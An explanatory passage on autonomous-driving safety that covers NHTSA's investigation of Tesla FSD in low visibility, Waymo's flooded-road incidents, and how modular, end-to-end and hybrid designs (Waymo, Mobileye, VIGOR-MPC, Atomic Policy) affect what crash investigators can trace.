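The latest US investigation of Tesla's supervised driving software (FSD) gives less information about what caused the crashes. According to EcoloAuto's *L'enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 that covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency as saying that the software failed to detect poor visibility or warned the driver too late, and that it "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

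This wording suggests that some part of Tesla's software tracks vehicles. It doesn't show whether the driving decision depended on that track, or whether the car would have braked if the track had been correct.

The file also can't show whether the end-to-end design was to blame. FSD relies only on cameras, according to the NHTSA description in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Glare can blind a camera whatever software processes its images, so a modular system with the same cameras might have missed the same vehicles, which an end-to-end system with radar might have detected.

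The number of relevant crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can check little of this, since Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's web page, nearly all of them redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

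In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases in federal filings. A filing that lists a system as engaged doesn't establish that the system caused the crash. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports nearly 50 special federal investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, but without the distance driven, that number doesn't show the crash rate. NHTSA's newer file on Tesla's driverless Cybercab, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), concerns how the company certified the vehicle and isn't a crash investigation.

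US investigators have also looked at Waymo robotaxis that entered flooded roads. A flood is hard to capture in an object list because the water may look like ordinary road and the space above it is empty. Investigators can tell from the car's route and speed that it drove into the water, but to find the cause they also need to know whether the software missed the water, misjudged its depth, or judged the depth correctly and continued anyway. A modular system records these steps separately only if its designers gave it a separate output for standing water.

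### Designs that combine the two

Waymo described its design in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. One part of its learned model combines camera, laser and radar data for quick reactions, and another, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a part that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. The parts exchange both structured outputs, such as objects and road layout, and numbers with no assigned meaning. Waymo can train the whole chain together. A separate layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it.

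The structured outputs keep several benefits of a modular system. Engineers can check a path against the listed objects, simulate traffic without generating every camera image, and read in a log what the car detected. But, as in UniAD, the path can also depend on the unlabelled numbers. Training the parts together also makes testing them separately less useful, because a change to one part can alter how the others behave.

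Mobileye keeps its components more separate. The company says its self-driving system has a camera subsystem and a radar-and-laser subsystem, and that each builds its own picture of the surroundings. In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argued that a network trained to imitate drivers also learns their common bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, so engineers need to add explicit rules.

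For decisions that two subsystems can't settle by a simple vote, such as where the lane runs, Mobileye uses three components. A primary component proposes an answer, a guardian judges whether it is acceptable, and a fallback supplies another answer if it isn't. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each is wrong once in 1,000 cases, independently of the others, this happens about

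3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 times in a million.

This design allows the components to be tested separately and makes faults easier to trace, but the calculation again assumes that the components fail independently. Snow that hides the lane markings could mislead all three. Both accounts are companies' descriptions of their own products, not independent tests of safety.

Smaller research systems divide the work differently. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach et al., 2026) uses a trained network to set the objective for a conventional controller, which then plans within explicit limits. The racing car handled tracks it had not trained on and needed over 90% less computation per step than the controller it had learned from. Its track limits are only as accurate as the perception that locates the track's edge, whereas FEARL's safety rules use a separate laser scanner.

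*Atomic Policy* (2026) adds a planner and a checker, both based on a vision-language model, to learned policies such as π0.5. The combination did better on unfamiliar tasks and let the researchers distinguish planning errors from failed grasps. But successful runs of a familiar stacking task took 128.6 seconds on average, compared with 61.6 for π0.5 alone. Waiting for the checker between blocks is practical for an arm, but a car approaching a stopped lorry has only a few seconds to react.
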